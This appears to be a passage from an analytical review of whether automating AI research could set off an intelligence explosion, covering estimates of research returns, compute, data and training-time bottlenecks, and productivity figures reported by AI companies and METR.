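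- Efficiency in running AI systems has the same returns as efficiency in training them, which is what the existing estimates measure.
- Both exponents stay at their historical averages while efficiency rises about 500-fold.
- The first doubling takes as long as it would today. Automation might in fact bring a large jump in effort, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.
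- Compute, data and the time that training takes do not slow progress.

Leaving out the jump in effort makes the estimate too slow, but the last assumption probably makes it too fast. The equation also cannot hold much beyond the tenfold point, because with the same numbers efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months, two months after that point.

The value of λ is a less obvious weakness. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 2.6 times, even though some of them will duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope that r, the ratio of the two exponents, is still about right because the errors may cancel. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents, not their ratio. If both are half as large, r is still 1.39, but the tenfold increase takes about 32 months.

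The starting pace matters as much. If efficiency triples each year, as older estimates suggest, the first doubling takes about seven and a half months and the tenfold increase takes 29 months. If r is 0.73, the bottom of one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, the tenfold increase never happens, because with β at 1.01 each doubling would take about 21% longer than the one before.

### Few series and poor proxies

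Bloom and colleagues had decades of figures on chips and crops. The record for AI software is much shorter, and several of the estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each subfield, not yearly measurements, so they had to assume that progress was steady, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up. Computer chess has better data because its programs have been rated for decades.

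Research effort is even harder to observe. Ideas move between subfields, so a count of papers on language misses some of the work that improved language models. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to research on computer vision. But counting every vision paper would overstate the effort, since most have nothing to do with language. Figures from OpenAI alone leave out the academic research that its staff build on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

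Other omissions could make the estimates of r too low. Most of the estimates cover only the first stage of training, in which a network learns from large amounts of text, and ignore post-training and better tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace one brilliant one, gains in ability would add more to research than estimated.

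The most serious problem probably shifts r in the other direction. Compute and staff grew together throughout the period, so we can't tell from the record what better software would have achieved on its own. Some apparent research gains may have been possible only because companies were buying more chips.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence of this. They started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. They trained a small Transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain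 from switching to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together brought only a 7.9-fold improvement because some of them overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gave a gap of about 77-fold. The Transformer therefore offered a larger efficiency gain to developers with more compute.

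They combined these results with other estimates to reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. The move to Transformers and a correction to how developers divide compute between larger networks and more data accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The value of both changes depended on scale. The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 88% figure relies on a long extrapolation. The finding that the gap widens with compute is better supported because it appeared within the range they tested.

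A widening gap can look like steady research progress. Suppose nobody has invented anything since the Transformer, but developers train larger ones every year. Comparing each year's model with an LSTM of the same compute would show efficiency rising every year, while comparing it with the original Transformer would show no improvement. An estimate of r based on the LSTM comparison would therefore count gains from buying more chips as gains from research.

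Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example of what this could mean for an explosion. Let capability be

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further achieves nothing until the company gets more chips, however many AI researchers it has.

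Real algorithms don't necessarily behave like this. According to Gundlach and colleagues, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency in the first stage of training grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Progress at a fixed scale was slower but did not stop. Leading companies also have enough compute now to benefit from algorithms that would have been useless to researchers in 2012. The dependence on scale is a good reason to expect r to be lower once compute stops growing, but it does not show how much lower.

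### Experiments instead of history

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of the historical record will add little, and that experiments are the best way to make progress. They propose these in particular:

- Researchers could vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much of the past improvement came from better data. If most of it did, an explosion driven by new algorithms would be less likely, unless AI systems could also improve the data.
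- A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves its software. If the teams with small budgets did nearly as well, a shortage of chips would matter less.
- Researchers could look for improvements in small training runs and then test whether they still work in larger ones.

Assigning budgets at random would separate the effects of compute and staff, which the historical record cannot do. But Ho and Whitfill admit that testing an idea at the largest scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford. Experiments on present teams also cannot show what would happen with a million AI researchers, far more than Jones's equation has been tested on.

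Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the trial. A company could run it with AI agents instead of people, or ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be opinions, but from people who decide how to divide research budgets.

### How near the threshold is

Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems already contribute enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". In their model, it requires

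r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from more efficient algorithms) > 1

Each gain is the proportional change in one quantity divided by the proportional change in the other. For r, they assumed that efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, so r is 1. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the scale that Ho, Denain and others fitted to 38 benchmarks. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points on this index, and they assumed that doubling efficiency does the same. This makes the last term about 6.5, so the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

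In other words, each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. One point was the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. At about 15% a point, the 4.5 points gained by doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort. Chan and colleagues assumed that relationship, and Cunningham and colleagues tried to check it.

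They compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required nearly a twelvefold gain.

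Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But the threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. Estimates of how fast efficiency grows range from Gundlach and colleagues' 2.5-fold a year to a tenfold figure that Anson Ho published in 2026 for the whole of AI development. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, the threshold changes as follows:

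| Growth in efficiency each year | r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

At the tenfold rate, even 9% would be enough to make acceleration self-sustaining, so the conclusion that it isn't yet depends on efficiency growing at roughly the slower rates.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would have added more than 17%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

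Passing the threshold need not lead to a lasting or general explosion. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible speed, for example, further work can at most double its speed. AI systems might also speed up only the parts of research where results are easy to check. Models could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other valuable work.

AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing a few figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company, the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, and the split of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems. They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to research. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026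 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

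## Compute, data, training time and tasks that resist automation

Chan and colleagues' estimate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within a year and a half assumes that AI systems do every research task and never run short of compute, data or time, but any of these assumptions could fail. They count such shortages among the frictions that could hold the loop back, and describe the evidence as mixed and in some cases indirect.

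### Tasks that people still have to do

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, 30 of them for programming, and an AI system makes the programming ten times faster. The project now takes 73 days, because the other 70 days of work remain, so research has become only 1.37 times as fast. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for programs that run on many processors at once. Under Amdahl's law, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster,

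overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes ten times faster | Overall speed-up if that share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Computer engineers regularly run into this limit. In *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture*, Kale (2019) gives the example of a program that can divide 99% of its work among 100 machines but runs only about 50 times faster.

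In AI research, the share of the work that is automated usually matters more than how fast the automated part runs. Making the programming a thousand times faster instead of ten would raise the overall speedup only from 1.37 times to 1.43 times. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% would raise the maximum possible speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

Amdahl's law applies to a project of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to work done with AI, also cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint that people with faster tools often take on bigger problems. In 100 days, the researchers above could do their usual 70 days of other work and ten times as much programming, work that would once have taken 370 days. They might reasonably call themselves 3.7 times as productive, though the original project would finish only 27 days sooner. The extra programming speeds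 up AI progress only if it helps answer useful questions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* predicts that AI will take over routine work and leave people with whatever is new in each task, which will then limit the speedup.

The ceiling stays put only as long as the automated share does. If AI systems keep taking over tasks, it rises, and the loop can keep accelerating if it rises fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast that is. In the model, a company has a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI systems, and its research consists of many tasks. AI progress helps in two ways. It raises capability, which here means the share of tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. With unlimited chips, the most research the company could do would be

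L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the number of researchers, α is the automated share, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, and the formula gives Amdahl's ceiling of ten when AI systems do 90% of the work. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, taken from a model of AI's effects on the economy, which raises the ceiling at 90% to about 370. Nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research, and Tadepalli allows values from 0 to 0.83.

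An intelligence explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a company can automate more tasks but has to spread the same chips across them. For example, if its chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it employs 1,000 people, it can at most double its research effort, however many tasks it automates.

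Tadepalli turned each requirement into a ratio that has to exceed 1. The one for efficiency is essentially r, applied to the cost of running AI systems:

efficiency ratio = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research staff ≈ 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

These are logarithmic rates, equal to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year. The capability ratio compares the growth in staff with how quickly the human share of the work shrinks. Tadepalli estimated this from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's test tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The capability ratio was about 3.5 after Tadepalli removed the part of the trend that came from more compute.

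All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only the efficiency ratio failed to exceed 1 in 37%, only the capability ratio in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, since its ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Efficiency is also the quantity researchers know least about, with published estimates of its growth differing by a factor of ten.

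In the model, people always keep some of the work, but their share shrinks quickly enough not to matter. That conclusion assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI systems. But deciding which experiment to run may take an experienced researcher only ten minutes, and a system that can finish a week of programming may still decide badly. If a few such tasks resist automation however long the horizon grows, the human share stops shrinking and sets a fixed limit on the speed of research. If people kept 2% of the work and nothing could substitute for it, research could still become fifty times as fast before levelling off.

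AI systems may also be much better at improving some parts of their own software than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two stages of training each use half of the compute, and AI systems can improve only one. Even if they reduced that stage's compute to zero, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient, and further gains would depend on improving the other stage.

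Advances outside software could in principle help overcome the bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues modeled research fields that help one another, such as software and chip design, and found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

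The hardware part of this loop is also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. If OpenAI's compute kept growing at its recent rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

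### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips for their experiments, and experiments already use most of the compute in AI R&D. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released model, and only 10% went to final training runs. If a million AI researchers shared the experimental compute that a thousand people use now, each would get a thousandth as much as a person does.

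The research organisation Forethought considers compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the worry that beyond some point, progress could not speed up any further without more compute. Whether that is right depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher may learn as much from one well-designed experiment as a careless one learns from ten, but she still has to test whether the idea works.

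Economists describe this trade-off with the same elasticity of substitution, σ, now applied to compute and labour. A common formula for research effort F is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ sets the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows what happens to research effort if compute stays the same, both inputs have equal weight, and only the number of researchers grows:

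| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, no number of researchers can more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, prove that a software intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the usual condition that r exceeds 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. A labour share of one third therefore effectively cuts r to a third, the same reduction that Ho and Whitfill calculated.

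Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies through 2024: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. A company trying to keep research costs down will use more of whichever input, compute or researchers, has become relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one can replace the other. For example, if researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2. Their data on staff numbers, salaries and chip rental prices gave them 27 observations, one per company per year.

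The first of two analyses of these data uses raw compute as the input. Compute had become far cheaper relative to staff, and companies had used much more of it per researcher, so σ was estimated at 2.58. This estimate suggests that extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute.

In the second, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run:

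number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ compute in the largest training runs

The factor x accounts for smaller tests, and equals 1,000 if a result at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the cost of each near-full-size experiment rose, and it rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

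The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone do not solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. The number of near-full-size experiments a company can run stays the same.

Participants in a forum discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* disagreed about whether compute would be a bottleneck. One doubted that it would, because the compute available for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. This participant thought it would be odd if researchers had stayed within a narrow range where both compute and labour mattered throughout that growth. Another replied that the number of near-full-size experiments had not grown in that time, and that more compute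 might well have stopped helping if nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet.

The data cannot settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The 90% estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a very different ratio. A wrong but constant ratio would not affect σ, but a changing one would, especially in the second analysis, where the assumption fixes the number of experiments for the whole period. In the first analysis, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, including the size of training runs should not have changed the result, yet the result changed completely. That favours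 the second analysis, despite its poorer data.

The most promising way around the problem is to learn more from small experiments. Engineers already use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how larger ones will perform. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to extrapolate by a fixed amount does not help, however large that amount is. To keep the loop accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. They could also waste fewer experiments by choosing better ideas to test. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems sometimes outperformed human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Some improvements also need little compute to test, such as the faster kernel that AlphaEvolve found for training Gemini, though a company would eventually run out of such improvements.

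### Data

Developers usually train a larger network on more text. If the supply of text stops growing, extra compute and algorithms that only use compute more efficiently both bring smaller gains. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers also pay experts to write example answers for AI systems to imitate, but people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that outperforms them.

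Better algorithms can reduce the need for text as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and others, who argued that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as adding data, because networks learn more from each example. If that continues, the software loop would itself ease the shortage of text. Developers can also use synthetic data, which AI systems write, or let a system learn from its own successful attempts, as they already do in mathematics and programming.

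Chan and colleagues think this could work for AI research, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. But each check takes compute. In PostTrainBench, one attempt at improving a small model takes up to ten hours on a high-end chip, so 10,000 practice attempts could take up to 100,000 chip-hours. The shortage of data would then become a shortage of compute, which would be worse if only tests on large models gave reliable results.

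Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. If an experiment on living cells takes two weeks, a laboratory can run at most 26 of them in sequence each year. A program that takes a minute to test can be tested more than 500,000 times in the same period. The laboratory can run many experiments at once, but it cannot use the results of one to design the next until the cells have grown.

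This difference means that an intelligence explosion could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, so a lack of data could hold AI systems back in medicine or management without stopping the loop. A narrow explosion would not produce Good's ultraintelligent machine unless its gains eventually spread to tasks whose results are harder to check. The gains might spread because better algorithms could learn more from each slow experiment, but they would have to spread without the fast feedback that produced them.

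### The time that training takes

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each new generation of AI needed a full run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

Competition limits this growth. In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued that runs longer than 14 or 15 months lose out to runs that start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI later put the limit at about nine months and expected the largest runs to reach it around 2027.

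The same reasoning suggests that faster progress would shorten training runs. Suppose a company wants the best possible system by a certain date, its methods improve at a steady rate g, and a run has to keep the methods it started with. Starting later means better methods but less time to use them. For a run of length T, the useful training is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T = 1/g. If efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1 and the best length is 11 months. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the best length falls to about five weeks.

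A company has to divide its efficiency gains between shorter training runs and better systems, however. It can use a doubling of training efficiency to halve the length of its next run or to train a better system in the same time. If efficiency rises fourfold between generations, the company could halve the run and still double the effective compute that goes into the new system. To keep shortening runs while improving systems, AI researchers have to find enough efficiency gains for both in every generation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* relies on such gains in its argument. It points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, and concludes that training time and fixed compute would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion.

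Developers can also improve an existing model without a new full training run, by giving it more post-training, better tools or better instructions. A round of such changes can take days or hours. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible workaround but say it is unclear how far it can go. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked this way, and its unchanged model limited what it could achieve. Quick rounds could supplement full training runs in the months between them.

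More chips do not always make a training run shorter. Trammell explains that experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some calculations must wait for the results of earlier ones. In training, each adjustment to a network's parameters starts from the result of the one before. If a run needs a million adjustments and each takes at least two seconds, it lasts at least 23 days no matter how many chips the company owns. Extra chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each one.

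A company also could not avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell imagines a network with ten trillion parameters, each limited to two values. Such a network would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and storing them all with present technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it within the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose a small number of experiments, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. The work must still proceed in sequence, even when each step involves thousands of parallel tests.

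Coordination, the limit Trammell added to the growth model, also gets harder as the number of AI researchers rises. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, under which communication effort grows with the square of team size. A team of ten has 45 pairs of members, while a team of a million has about 500 billion. Developers have begun to build software to help with coordination, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more AI agents at once.

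A harder problem is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could eventually make a group of AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size. But finding out how to make a larger group useful also requires research, and the experiments take time and compute.

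## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies now use large groups of AI agents in their own research, and in 2026 several published figures on the results. The figures cover three quantities that people often confuse: the share of the work that AI does, the productivity of the staff, and the pace at which the company's AI systems improve. Good's argument is about the pace of improvement, so the other two matter only if they raise it.

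Suppose ten engineers together finish one improvement to a model each month, and AI then takes over 80% of their programming. If checking the AI's code takes all the time they save, they still finish one improvement a month. If checking is quick, they might prepare twice as many experiments, which doubles their productivity. But if the company's chips were already fully booked, the extra experiments wait in a queue and the models improve no faster.

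Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do in tests. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that most existing data comes from such benchmarks and may not reflect how much work companies have automated, or what that automation leads to.

### How much of the work AI does

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

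Counting lines of code gives a routine test the same weight as a decisive change to the training method, and it leaves out all research work other than programming. Anthropic therefore proposed a broader index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises.

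The Chinese news site IT之家 described how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated its level of automation. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

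The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but its exact size depends on Claude's judgement of its own role, and two copies of one model may share a bias. The figure is also weak evidence of how much faster research has become. If the 26% had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, then by Amdahl's law research would be only 1.35 times as fast, assuming nothing else changed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agent hours measure resources used rather than research progress, since an hour spent retrying a failed command counts as much as an hour spent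 finding a bug.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January 2026, the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they did more of every type of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Some teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output, but this may understate their role in it, because a decision to drop a project may take two sentences while the code for it takes thousands of lines. The agents also needed help with work that someone had already planned. Researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks the agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours.

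Based on these results, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that the overall pace of progress would probably rise more slowly than its usage figures. For example, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

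### What AI systems can do under test

The most widely cited measure of ability is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks that people have also completed, and it takes the time a person needed as the difficulty of each task. It then fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the system's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If a system has a horizon of 16 hours and b is 0.8, it succeeds on about 75% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 64-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% only on tasks shorter than about three hours. The horizon measures how long the work would take a person, and the system itself may finish much sooner.

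Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. The horizon grew eightfold in the second of those years, doubling every four months. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee judged their own January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 much too conservative, with about ten months of the year still left.

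METR then ran short of tasks. A horizon estimate needs some tasks that the system usually fails, and these now take a person days or weeks, so paying people to complete them for comparison is expensive. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a longer and more varied set of tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential. Results were much worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

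Anthropic's internal tests show a similar divide. In one, Claude has to speed up the code for training a small model as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not carry over to real training.

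In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which matters for self-improvement because a company needs methods that work on those models.

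Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended decided whose next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64% and 20% would have the better idea about 42% of the time. So the test supports Anthropic's claim that Claude's judgement is improving, but doesn't show that it is better than a researcher's.

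The study of unpublished conference papers that Salvaggio describes is a harder test, because the agents could not have seen the answers in their training data and had to pursue a whole research question instead of a single step. They could build the software but chose hypotheses badly. Together with METR's evaluation task, the study suggests that AI systems are far better at carrying out a plan than at deciding which plan is worth carrying out. This may explain why Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work but completes none of it alone.

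### How much more the staff get done

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies for research. His conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussion. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and code output rises by a factor M while the rest stays the same, then

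gain in research output = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.83 times. The 0.5 is a guess, based on what people he asked found reasonable.

This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is exactly 1. Kwa found that other values barely change the result:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
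|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is of little use without other work, as in the top row, researchers spend less time coding once it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to have made coding enormously faster, which would free a great deal of time for other work. If code can stand in for other work, as in the bottom row, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. These two effects nearly cancel, so the two rows nearly agree. This is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

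The quality of the code is a bigger source of doubt. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers' code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range, and assuming that AI helps less with the most critical code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Staff may also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered with otherwise, such as one that charts how the tasks in a project depend on one another. However, the model may underestimate the gain in another way, because it assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. Kwa's central estimate was a gain of about 2.5 times.

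In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, staff gave a higher figure. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR also runs such surveys, which METR (2026) defends as a cheap but flawed complement to other evidence. It considers their worst problem to be that people can't answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

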